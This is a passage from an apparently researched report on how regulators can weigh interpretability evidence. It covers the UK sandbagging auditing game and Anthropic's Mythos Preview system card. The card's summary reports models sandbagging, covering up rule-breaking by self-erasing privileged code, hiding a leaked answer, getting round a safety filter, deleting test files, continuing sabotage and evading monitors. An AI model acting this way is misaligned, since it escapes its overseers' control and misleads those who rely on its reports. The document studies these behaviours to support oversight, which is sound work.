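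Headlines had less room for qualifications, as in Tahir's *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI* (2026) and Tom's Guide's *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'*, which went on to describe the discovery as Claude's "own brain space". Martindale's *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'* (2026) was more cautious, attributing the claim to the company and putting "thoughts" in quotation marks. According to Bergmann's *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (2026), both supporters and critics often thought Anthropic was claiming that its models were conscious, despite the disclaimer in Anthropic's paper.

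### Whether the language inflates expectations

People usually assume that private thoughts are more honest than public statements. A regulator who hears that a company has read its model's thoughts may therefore give the resulting description more weight than anything the model said, even though most of the description's specific claims could be false. Šekrst and Geld warn that such a regulator might treat the description as testimony. They also warn that the regulator might make the opposite mistake and clear a model because no suspicious description appeared, which the blackmail simulation shows would be unsafe.

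Their warning about regulators rests on reasoning, without data on how officials have interpreted these claims, and Bergmann's observation concerns public reactions to a different paper. The best way to find out would be to give officials the same results in two versions, one about thoughts and one about descriptions of activations, and have them decide what evidence they would still require from the developer.

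The psychological research that Šekrst and Geld cite gives indirect support. In a 2005 experiment on "choice blindness", participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers then secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants to explain their choice. Many did not notice the swap and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. A later analysis found few systematic differences in language between these explanations and explanations of real choices. The researchers knew which explanations were wrong only because they had recorded the original decisions.

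Geld's earlier work found that people judge whether an artificial agent is genuine by surface cues such as politeness and responsiveness, which its designer controls. Fluent writing could have a similar effect here, and the developers of the natural language autoencoder deliberately trained it to write fluently. In the blackmail simulation, the tool produced the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", which seems to need no interpretation, whereas a reader shown a probe's score of 0.7 would ask what it means.

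Mental language has a reasonable defence. People use words such as "plan" and "believe" because they help predict behaviour, and can use them for a model in the same practical sense as the previous section used "goal". The claim that Claude planned to rhyme with "rabbit" implied that changing the plan would change the line, and about half the time it did. The claim that Claude mistook an English speaker for a Russian one led researchers to faulty training data. A purely numerical account of the same activations probably would not have. Such words also help legislators and the public follow research that affects them, since "the model suspected a test" is much easier to understand than a statement about directions in a list of numbers.

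This defence works best for claims that researchers have tested, because the test gives the mental term a definite meaning. It is weaker for the tool's output in general. Descriptions that captured beliefs and plans in the practical sense should help people predict what a model will do, but Karvonen and colleagues found no such help for ordinary behaviours. Popular language also suggests things that the practical definition leaves out, such as sincerity and conscious experience.

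Šekrst and Geld suggest that reports separate the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part meant to explain it, and label any untested explanation as a hypothesis. They also suggest that developers publish how often the checkable claims are false, and assume that the uncheckable ones are false at least as often.

Developers could do something similar in plain English without giving up mental terms altogether. In a report to a regulator, a company could replace the claim that Claude thought it was being tested on 26 per cent of coding problems with "for 26 per cent of problems, at least one of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned a test, compared with 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions". This is a little longer, but it lets the regulator ask who wrote the descriptions, how often they are wrong and why the company chose 50.

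## Testing for concealed capabilities: the UK sandbagging exercise

A model could also mislead a regulator about what it can do. If it sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on a test of some skill, its developer may conclude that it lacks the skill. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published an exercise in which investigators tried to identify which of five models were sandbagging. They mostly failed, although further training was a good way to recover the hidden skills.

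### Why safety rules depend on capability tests

Many safety rules take effect only once a model can do something dangerous. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the model's hacking ability triggered safeguards even for use inside the company, including encrypting the model's files and monitoring all work in which it uses tools.

Suppose a rule of this kind applies to any model that solves at least 60 per cent of a set of hacking problems, and a model that could solve 70 per cent sandbags and solves only 35. The developer would release the model without the safeguards, believing it had followed the rule. A test can also understate ability for other reasons, such as a badly worded prompt. The EU's code of practice requires developers to minimise sandbagging during tests and to leave a safety margin in case tests understate what a model can do.

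### How the exercise worked

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. The first team prepared the five models and trained two of them, code-named Cedar and Oak, to underperform on certain tests. A hidden trigger restored their normal performance, so the organisers could confirm that the ability remained. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking challenges that involved software tools.

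The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, did not sandbag. They were included to measure false alarms, since investigators could otherwise catch every sandbagger by accusing every model. Baobab and Maple had harmless but distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages.

The investigators received the complete models and their scores on tests of reasoning, programming, science, hacking and tic-tac-toe. They did not know which models were sandbagging or how the first team had trained them. They could compare each model with a smaller one that they knew was not sandbagging, but not with the other models under investigation, because a real evaluator may have only one model to examine.

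In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes. In the second, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models on correct answers. To win, they had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 per cent to both sandbagging models and at most 50 per cent to every honest model.

| Model | Truth | Estimate before training was allowed | Estimate after |
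|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The investigators classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They missed one of the two sandbaggers each time. They wrongly accused all three honest models at first, and two of the three after training. Their first report described Cedar, the sandbagger they had missed, as "the only model that should be deployed". Their correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because they were most suspicious of its reasoning scores, which it was not holding down.

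These figures come from too few models to serve as error rates. Tossing a coin for each model would get at most one of the five right about 19 per cent of the time. In *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a commentary on the results, Taylor and Bloom stress that one team of investigators and ten models, including five from a practice round, cannot provide statistical guarantees. The result also depended on how hard the first team tried. In the practice round, with simpler models, the investigators caught one sandbagger, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no honest model.

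### What transcripts, prompts and probes found

The investigators found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts but a lot that seemed suspicious in those of honest models. Baobab scored 49.9 per cent on the science questions, and an automated reviewer suggested that a score so close to half might be a deliberate attempt to look unremarkable. Yew was a copy of the trusted comparison model with extra layers that only made it look larger. The investigators expected a larger model to do better and mistook its ordinary failures for sandbagging.

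Prompting also misled the investigators. They showed the models examples of correct answers and tried 16 other prompts, including some, such as Bible verses, that should not have helped an honest model. Honest models' scores rose as well, and Cedar improved less than Yew. The investigators never found a principled way to tell a suspicious improvement from an innocent one.

Deception probes, of the kind Apollo Research developed, did better on Cedar. Cedar's scores were high across many tests, more consistently than any other model's. The investigators gave this evidence little weight because they could not tell whether the probes were detecting deception or something else. They had some reason for doubt, since Baobab's double negatives repeatedly triggered its probe, and Maple's scores looked high when compared with a small set of ordinary conversations but not with a larger one.

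Oak's probe did not work at all. The investigators found this when they instructed Oak to underperform and the probe's score did not rise. A developer could easily run the same check before relying on a probe. Passing would not guarantee that the probe detects sandbagging that nobody asked for, but a probe that fails is useless. Better probes may now exist, since those that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained catch some lies that leave no trace in the text. However, a model can fail a hacking challenge without stating anything false, so a probe that detects lies may still miss sandbagging.

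Taylor and colleagues tried more methods after they knew the answers. Probes trained specifically on sandbagging did about as well as the deception probes and also missed Oak. Sparse autoencoders found features related to errors, hedging and refusal in both sandbaggers. But the first team had made both sandbaggers from an ordinary Llama model, and the strongest feature in that model during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests. Investigators might have mistaken that for sandbagging too.

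### Why further training can reveal a hidden ability

Prompting does not change a model's weights, so a model that tends to underperform on a test may do so however investigators word the question. Further training changes the weights and can remove that tendency.

For each test, the investigators chose a problem that the model had struggled with, trained the model repeatedly on a single correct solution, and then measured its score on the test again. One solution usually contains little information about how to solve the other problems, so a large increase in the score suggests that the model already had most of the skill.

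The method restored full performance in both sandbaggers when the example came from the right test, and it led the investigators to catch Cedar. They ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges. When the researchers tried it on them after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

Training sometimes improved honest models too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and so did the trusted comparison model on some reasoning problems. Most models became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always replied the same way, so they could copy the winning moves. Oak gained 35 points on hacking after training, but its hidden trigger raised its score by only 13, so roughly 22 of those points probably came from ordinary improvement. A jump in score after training is therefore good evidence that the model can now do the task, but much weaker evidence that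 it was holding back before.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers use this kind of training before they rely on a score. This suits rules based on capability. If the model in the earlier example scores 70 per cent after training, the developer can apply the safeguards without first establishing why it scored 35 before. A developer might object that the retrained model is not the one it plans to release. This objection is reasonable if the weights stay inside the company, but not if they are public, because anyone could then retrain the model.

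Detecting sandbagging would still be useful. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways, and that a developer who only trained the behaviour away would not learn this.

### Why failed training does not prove absence

If training brings out an ability, the developer knows the model has it. Otherwise, the ability may be absent, or the developer may have used the wrong training.

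Training Oak on a reasoning problem raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its hacking score. During the game, the investigators had trained it on reasoning and programming, seen no improvement on hacking and become less suspicious. Cedar's hidden abilities had been easier to find because training it on one task often restored its performance on others.

Developers may also lack good examples. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, found that training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover a hidden skill. They warned that this method may be unreliable when such demonstrations are unavailable, for instance because the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who would write them. Reinforcement learning does not need demonstrations, because it rewards success instead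 of supplying answers. However, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found that it failed to bring out some hidden abilities that training on correct examples recovered.

Results from the UK models may also not apply to a model that sandbags to pursue its own goals. Taylor and colleagues think their models may have been easier to retrain, because a model with its own goals might resist retraining. Their models may also have been harder to detect, because the first team trained them directly to underperform. A model without such training would probably have to reason about when to fail, and a monitor might catch that reasoning.

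### Looking for abilities inside the model

Several 2026 studies tried to find or restore hidden abilities by working on a model's internals. The clearest success was Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*. They recorded the activations of small models on 40 questions, once while each model answered honestly and once while it sandbagged. The average difference between the two sets of activations gave them a direction at each layer. Then, while the model was sandbagging, they reset its activations along that direction to the honest value at a single layer.

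This recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96 per cent of the lost accuracy. Because the researchers had not changed any weights, the recovery is strong causal evidence that the ability was present. But the method requires recordings of the same model behaving honestly on the same kind of question, which an auditor who suspects sandbagging doesn't have. The single-layer edit also failed on another group of models whose sandbagging worked differently.

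Other methods need less prior knowledge but give less definite answers. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) tested a small add-on that trains a model to describe behaviours it has learned. With the add-on, the two UK sandbagging models reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of responses, compared with 15.8 per cent for models with other planted faults. One such report therefore roughly doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. The reports did not identify the tasks on which the UK models underperformed. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found highly unusual activations on multiple-choice questions in a model trained to fail them. Such a signal needs careful checking before it is treated as evidence of sandbagging. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found that their probes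 also flagged 99 per cent of examples from models with harmless extra training.

A model's activations can contain information that its answers don't reveal. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), researchers reworded prompts, and a Gemma model's accuracy at telling tests from real use fell from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent. A probe on its activations could still separate the two almost perfectly. This does not prove that the model has a hidden ability, because a model does not necessarily use everything that a probe can read, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes. For instance, a model might represent that a program has a security flaw without being able to exploit the flaw.

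Regulators would ideally learn of a dangerous ability before it appears. In early 2025, Sharkey and colleagues listed predicting when a model will acquire specific abilities as one of the field's goals, and they considered most of those goals far from satisfactory progress. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* proposes the same use, but finds that current methods cannot automatically locate the relevant circuits in large models. The methods also cannot translate the results into a subject expert's terms while showing how much the translation leaves out. Without that measure, a developer cannot treat the results of searching a model's internals as a complete list of its abilities.

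### Three statements a developer might make

Suppose a developer wants to show that the model that scored 35 per cent falls below the 60 per cent limit. The developer could make any of three statements that sound similar but need very different evidence.

Ordinary test records can support the claim that the model scored low, provided the developer discloses the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. The regulator learns what the model did under those conditions, but not the most it could do.

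Even a true statement that investigators found no sign of deliberate underperformance may give a regulator very little information. Across the two phases of the UK exercise, the investigators cleared a model three times and were wrong twice. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when the company pushed it to evade its monitors. This makes it less reassuring when the monitors detect nothing, though it does not show that the model sandbags unprompted.

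The value of the statement depends on how often the method catches sandbagging. A regulator might start with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model is sandbagging and use a method that wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest models. If the method catches 90 per cent of sandbaggers, a clean result reduces the suspicion to about 1 per cent. If it catches only half, the suspicion falls to about 6 per cent. Developers can measure the detection rate on models they have trained to sandbag, but nobody knows how well that rate carries over to a model that sandbags without such training.

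Present evidence cannot prove that the model lacks the capability. The developer can make a narrower claim, for example that the model never scored above 40 per cent, 20 points below the limit, after training on 16 correct solutions to each kind of hacking problem. A regulator could reasonably accept this claim for the purpose of the rule, provided the developer repeats the test when better methods appear.

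Internal evidence helps most with the second statement. The probes pointed to Cedar when transcripts and prompts had suggested it was not sandbagging, so a similar result could help a developer decide which model to investigate further and where to spend limited time on training. The Oak result showed that a low probe score would not justify skipping the training.

The most effective method in the exercise required training the model, not interpreting its activations. The AI Security Institute notes that outside testers do not always have permission to do this. A regulator checking a claim about capability should therefore ask for permission to train the model before asking for its activations, if it has to choose between them.

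## Internal evidence in a release decision: Claude Mythos Preview

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers had planted a problem and could check whether investigators found it. A developer deciding what to do with a new model has no known answer to check its findings against. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on April 7, shows how one company used interpretability in that situation. The accompanying *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the risk that the model would act against its developer's intentions and contribute to serious harm.

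Anthropic did not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It offered access only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive cybersecurity, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic did not say that interpretability played a part in that choice. Interpretability mattered more in assessing whether the company could trust the model with much of its own engineering and research. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

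### Incidents during internal use

Staff began using an early version on February 24, after a 24-hour safety review that found no evidence of consistent harmful goals. Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it stopped every similar evaluation that other staff were running. In rare cases, the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

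The review had missed the worst of this behaviour, partly because it was rare. Monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. If test conversations produced them at a rate of one in a million, 100,000 conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one. Everyday use and automated monitoring of the model's text revealed the problem, and researchers then examined the activations to work out what had happened. They studied several early versions. After the company changed the training, it found no clear cover-ups in the final version.

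### How the company chose and used features

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. They started with a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). An automated system produced contrasting pairs of examples for these concepts, which the researchers used to find the matching features. They later added features that had stood out in individual transcripts.

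They then sampled transcripts from the model's later training at intervals and recorded each feature's highest value in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if that value fell in the top 1 per cent relative to a reference set. A system based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the feature had an innocent cause, such as the model reading about deception or writing a deceitful character. People reviewed the most worrying groups that remained.

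Each feature would therefore flag about 1 per cent of transcripts resembling the reference set, even if none contained a problem. Fifty features that responded independently would together flag about 39 per cent of them. The method relies heavily on automated sorting, but Anthropic does not report how often the sorting discards a real problem. Anthropic does report that its separate, text-based monitoring of training detected about 90 per cent of a set of realistic reward hacks in a test. Neither document gives a comparable figure for the features.

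One feature, labelled "strategic manipulation", became active while the model searched a computer for the criteria by which its work would be graded. In another episode, the model had to delete files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it considered doing so. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it internally represented as moral ones. The company sometimes fixed training problems found through such features. It did not train the model directly to suppress these features, as doing so could have made them less reliable.

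### What the features showed during cover-ups

Anthropic describes two cover-ups in detail. In the first, the model lacked permission to edit certain files. It found a way to run code with greater privileges by inserting it into a configuration file, called the approach "sneaky", and designed the code to erase itself afterwards. In a comment, it gave the plausible reason that this would keep later file comparisons tidy. As it ran the clean-up, features for strategic manipulation became active. The activation verbaliser, an early version of the natural language autoencoder, described the step as "cleanup to avoid detection".

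In the second, the model had instructions not to read the database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted the leaked value without disclosing the leak and widened the margin of error so the estimate would look "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests the leak was an accident. Features for cheating and for holding privileged information became active once the answer appeared.

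In the second case, readers could tell from the model's reasoning that it was hiding something, so the activations mainly helped distinguish the accident from the concealment. The activations were more useful in the first case, where the comment contained an innocent explanation. In its summary, Anthropic concludes from such evidence that the early versions were "aware their actions were deceptive".

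That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A feature for concealment might respond to any code that erases its own traces, whatever the reason for writing it. In another session, a safety filter stopped the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, and the model planned a way round the filter. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations became active. But according to the verbaliser, the model's view was that "the task legitimately requires this exact pattern". Anthropic decided that in this case the features tracked the act of getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. It therefore drew different conclusions about awareness from similar features in different episodes, and it chose between those conclusions partly by relying on the verbaliser, which is known to invent details.

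Steering experiments also make a high feature reading harder to interpret, because it could come before either misconduct or a refusal. In one session, the model searched the memory of a running program for login credentials. When researchers weakened a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", the model stopped searching and used ordinary methods for the task. Strengthening the feature also made the search less common, because the model more often refused to continue. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad behaviour more common and a larger one suppressed it. The card reports no such experiment on the two cover-ups.

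Some of the features that mattered would also have been hard to guess, because a reviewer choosing features by name would probably have watched for anger. Steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" states made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Unsteered transcripts also showed more positive emotion just before destructive actions than before harmless ones.

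### How often the model seemed to recognise a test

Anthropic also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so in its output. The tests came from its automated audit, in which another AI model plays the user and invents difficult situations. Researchers removed scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. They applied the verbaliser to the token just before each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its upcoming response. Another model judged whether the verbaliser's description referred to a test.

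The result depends heavily on the unit of counting.

| What is counted | Share with signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| Single turns in the audit | 7.6%, mostly unwritten |
| Separate conversations in the audit | About 29%, unwritten |
| Whole investigations in the audit | More than half |
| Single turns in ordinary coding sessions | 0.3%, all unwritten |

The card's summary describes the 29 per cent as a share of "transcripts", but the detailed results show that it is a share of conversations as the model experiences them. One investigation can contain several of these conversations, because the automated tester can go back and take a conversation in a new direction. The share for whole investigations is higher because a single flagged turn counts the whole investigation, and because some investigations end with a debriefing that discusses evaluation openly. A further 9.4 per cent of turns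 were too ambiguous to classify.

The coding sessions served as a control. The tool flagged seven of about 2,700 turns across 465 sessions, and therefore at most 1.5 per cent of sessions. The difference from the audit is too large to be chance, but it could partly reflect subject matter, because dramatic situations are much more common in the audit than in ordinary coding. Anthropic accepts that false readings may be more common in high-stakes use.

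As a second measure, researchers built a probe from pairs of prompts that described the same situation with and without calling it a test. Its readings correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's, but the company had more confidence in cases that both tools flagged. In one, the model was playing a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace and refused to help a user buy weapons-grade uranium. Its reasoning discussed nuclear proliferation and never mentioned a test, but the verbaliser described a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

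### Suppressing the signs of recognition

Recognising a test matters most if it makes the model behave better. To check whether this happened, Anthropic repeated the audit on an early version of the model while suppressing the relevant representations. Researchers derived three directions from contrasting prompts. The first captured the difference between an agent that recognises a test and one that doesn't, the second between monitored and unmonitored output, and the third between an agent that changes its behaviour when observed and one that doesn't. They then steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every layer. They kept the steering strength to about a tenth of the typical size of the model's activations, because stronger steering began to produce strange output.

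Any disturbance to the activations might change behaviour, so they also tried directions with no connection to safety, such as the difference between sentences about a train arriving at a station and sentences about a train leaving one. These controls had smaller or statistically insignificant effects.

Suppressing the signs of recognition made the model mention tests less often and misbehave somewhat more. The largest increase was in helping users with harmful requests. Deception rose slightly, though no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with the suppression, the model misbehaved less than the company's earlier models did without it.

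These results suggest that the ordinary audit slightly overstates how reliably the model refuses harmful requests. They also provide some evidence against the more serious possibility that the model conceals dangerous aims whenever it expects to be observed. But a model could represent a test in a way that the three directions miss, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose such a model. Anthropic also didn't use the method in its most realistic tests, which gave the model real tools and copies of the company's own code.

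### The model's written reasoning

Developers can read a model's chain of thought far more easily than its activations, so it matters how much the chain of thought leaves out. Anthropic writes that it has little confidence that any leading model will describe its reasoning completely and accurately, and cites earlier studies in which models left out unflattering information.

The company claims more narrowly that Mythos Preview probably cannot do long, step-by-step reasoning about a subject without some sign of it in the text. In one test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model performed no worse. It had therefore been using the ordinary meaning of the words rather than a code hidden in the phrasing. But a simple act of sabotage may not need long reasoning.

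Some measurements are less reassuring. Outside testers had an early version of Mythos Preview continue research work in which previous steps had already sabotaged the project. The model actively continued the sabotage in 12 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. In 65 per cent of those cases, its output did not match its reasoning, compared with 5 per cent for Opus 4.6. Across all cases, the mismatch rate was therefore about 8 per cent for Mythos Preview and less than 0.2 per cent for Opus 4.6. The set-up was artificial, and Anthropic reports no sabotage in the testers' evaluations that began without it.

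On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which a model must complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, Mythos Preview went undetected about 4 per cent of the time when it reasoned at length. Earlier models almost never avoided detection, because they tended to discuss the side task in their reasoning. OpenAI's more recent card for GPT-6 Astra also reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

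An error in training may have contributed. In about 8 per cent of training episodes, the code that scored the model's work had access to the model's reasoning, which can reward a model for reasoning that looks good. Anthropic does not know how much effect this had. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The verbaliser sometimes found things that were missing from the model's reasoning. One training task prohibited macros, which are small automated programs. The model used them anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it had not. Its text never mentioned a grader, but the verbaliser described the line as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". In another task, the model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify test files. The verbaliser referred to a grader at roughly 10 per cent of tokens in that episode, while the sparse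 autoencoder showed no feature for grading. Anthropic chose to trust the verbaliser and suspected the autoencoder was too small. It did not test whether thoughts of a grader had influenced the model's actions.

A model's chain of thought can be very useful for monitoring even when it is incomplete. A monitor that read only the chain of thought flagged 96 per cent of SHADE-Arena conversations chosen for their stealthiness, and 1.2 per cent of ordinary internal traffic. It also flagged 72 per cent of artificial examples in which a model planned something harmful within a single response.

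### The weight of internal evidence in the risk judgement

In its risk assessment, Anthropic separately considers whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed despite the company's safeguards. Internal evidence contributes mainly to the first question, usually by supporting other evidence.

| Question | Main evidence | Part played by activations |
|---|---|---|
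| Had training rewarded harmful behaviour? | Checks of training tasks and text-based review of transcripts | Flagged further episodes for people to review |
| Did the model misbehave in real work? | Internal use, staff reports and monitoring | Helped to interpret the incidents |
| Did it behave well only because it recognised tests? | Real internal use | Steering, as a second source of evidence |
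| Could it keep a harmful plan secret? | Tests with secret tasks and passwords | None described |
| Would anyone notice a harmful action? | Text-based monitors, code review and security controls | None described |

The company then considers six ways the model could contribute to a disaster, such as sabotaging safety research or copying its own weights to an outside server. For each one it lists mitigating factors and rates them weak or moderate. None of the factors is a current interpretability method, although the company draws on the audit, and so indirectly on the steering results, in judging that the model is unlikely to attempt these things. In one factor, it cites expected progress in interpretability as an obstacle to future sabotage.

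Without the internal evidence, the company would probably have reached the same overall conclusion, but with less confidence that the model's good behaviour in tests was genuine. Its caution seems reasonable given one of its own exercises, in which researchers trained a model to insert bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit missed this model, but text-based monitoring detected its harmful behaviour.

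Monitoring has serious weaknesses too. A staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to evade the system that monitors internal use. The best strategy that people devised escaped detection almost every time. Anthropic relies partly on the model not knowing about such weaknesses. It expressed only "moderate confidence" that the model had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk.

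### The cards that followed

Anthropic's next major release, in June, was Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards (*System Card*, 2026). In its launch announcement, Anthropic summarised the model's alignment with a behavioural result, reporting that misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. The company rated Fable 5's alignment risk as very low. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed in September.

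Meanwhile the company had begun to measure internal evaluation awareness regularly. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), compares the shares of transcripts that scored 6 or more. They were 32 per cent for Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, which the company released in November.

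These figures are not directly comparable with the 29 per cent for Mythos Preview, because the older method counted any sign of unwritten awareness of being tested, whereas the newer one requires a link to something the model did. On a plain reading, 43 per cent is more worrying, because it implies that this awareness shaped the model's choices in that share of the transcripts.

But the judge's opinion that awareness and a choice were connected is weaker evidence than an experiment that removes the awareness and measures the change. Cheema complains that the card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed behaviour. The 43 per cent would hardly matter if the model only became more polite when it suspected a test, but if it became more honest, the audit would overstate its honesty in ordinary use.

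### What an outsider could check

Anthropic made every choice that could have affected the result for Mythos Preview. It chose the concepts, features and examples, and used its own models to sort the flagged transcripts, describe activations and classify whether those descriptions referred to tests. None of this was improper, and no outsider had the access to do it instead.

The card also omits details that an outsider would need to judge the method. It does not give the full list of monitored concepts, the number of transcripts that the feature system sampled, or the share of flagged transcripts that the sorting removed. It presents three flagged episodes as a few examples of many, so readers cannot tell whether they are typical. For the two cover-ups, it does not show how active the same features were in similar sessions where the model had permission for the same actions.

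Outside testers received more access to the model's behaviour than to its internals. The group that measured the mismatch between reasoning and output worked with two unreleased versions and could read their full reasoning, but the card does not mention access to activations. Andon Labs tested only an earlier version, and Anthropic wrote that it regretted being unable to provide the final one. For the 5.2 models, the table of contents in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists an outside report on capabilities from METR. It also describes the new alignment risk update as a "delta", meaning it sets out changes from an earlier assessment, so a reader needs both documents.

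Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of the April risk update to prevent misuse or protect commercial information. The company gave the full text to an internal team that challenges its conclusions, and promised to share it with some external reviewers and ask them whether the removals were appropriate. This is a useful check on whether the company has hidden something embarrassing, but it does not let the reviewers repeat an experiment on the model's activations.

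Outsiders who compare the summary with the detailed results can still see the difference between 29 per cent of conversations and more than half of investigations. Researchers can also test the tools on open models, as Lek and colleagues did when they found that most statements from a later version of the verbaliser had no support in the text. But they cannot establish from open models alone how often the tool was wrong about Mythos Preview.

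### Publishing findings against one's own interest

There is good reason to believe much of what Anthropic published, even though outsiders could not check it. A company that sells AI models has little to gain from inventing evidence that its model hid mistakes or tried to fool a grader. Courts sometimes give extra weight to statements against the speaker's own interest for the same reason. Anthropic also disclosed the training error, the failed audit and the weaknesses in its monitoring, most of which outsiders would probably never have learned about otherwise. These disclosures are evidence that the company looked for problems seriously and did not suppress everything it found.

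The argument has limits because the disclosures partly served the company's interest. The most serious incidents involved early versions, and the card describes the final model as the best aligned that the company had released. Reporting problems it has found and fixed can improve a developer's reputation, and a model that can break out of a secure test environment sounds impressively capable. Publication was also not entirely spontaneous, because the company's own policy commits it to publish a discussion of risk when it releases a significantly more capable model.

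The company's candour makes its reports of concealment more credible, because it had reasons to leave them out. Candour gives much less support to the statement that the model has no consistent harmful goals. The company would have wanted to reach that conclusion, and even an honest company could publish every problem it found and still have missed the most important one.

Voluntary disclosure can also become less informative over time. In April the company reported the effects of suppressing the model's awareness of tests, including an increase in misbehaviour. According to cheema, the November card reported more test awareness in its model than in any of the three earlier models used for comparison, but readers could no longer tell how that awareness affected behaviour.

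## Standards of evidence regulators could set

Anthropic's findings about Mythos Preview may well be right, but nobody outside the company could test them. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call an assurance "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check behind it, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. The claim may still be true, but regulators risk giving it more weight than the evidence justifies.

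A regulator can reduce this danger by specifying what a developer must submit with any claim about a model's internals, and by setting in advance which decisions such a claim may support. It can do this without telling developers which interpretability method to use.

### Seven questions to ask of a claim

Suppose a developer writes in its safety report that "an internal audit found no hidden goals". A regulator could ask the seven questions in the table about that sentence. The last column gives a reason for each, usually a result from the experiments described earlier.

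| Question | What the developer should submit | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim? | The model version, the behaviour, the conditions, and what the auditors looked for | A search that covers few relevant situations can find nothing and still be described accurately |
| How often is the method wrong on known cases? | Misses and false alarms at the threshold in actual use | One probe ranked lies well but flagged none of 139 at its usual threshold |
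| Does it beat chance and cheaper methods? | The same test on random directions or an untrained model, and by questioning the model or reading transcripts | A text search found the key documents in one auditing game as well as a sparse autoencoder did |
| Does the internal feature affect behaviour? | The result of changing it, including effects on unrelated behaviour | A probe can read information that the model never uses |
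| Does it work in blind trials? | Results on models with planted problems, mixed with sound models | Investigators in the UK exercise first accused all three honest models |
| Can outsiders repeat it? | A report from an independent team with enough access | One detection rate fell from 96 to 73 per cent after outsiders corrected the code |
| Does it still hold for this model? | New results after further training or a change of use | Later training can alter the mechanism that the method relies on |

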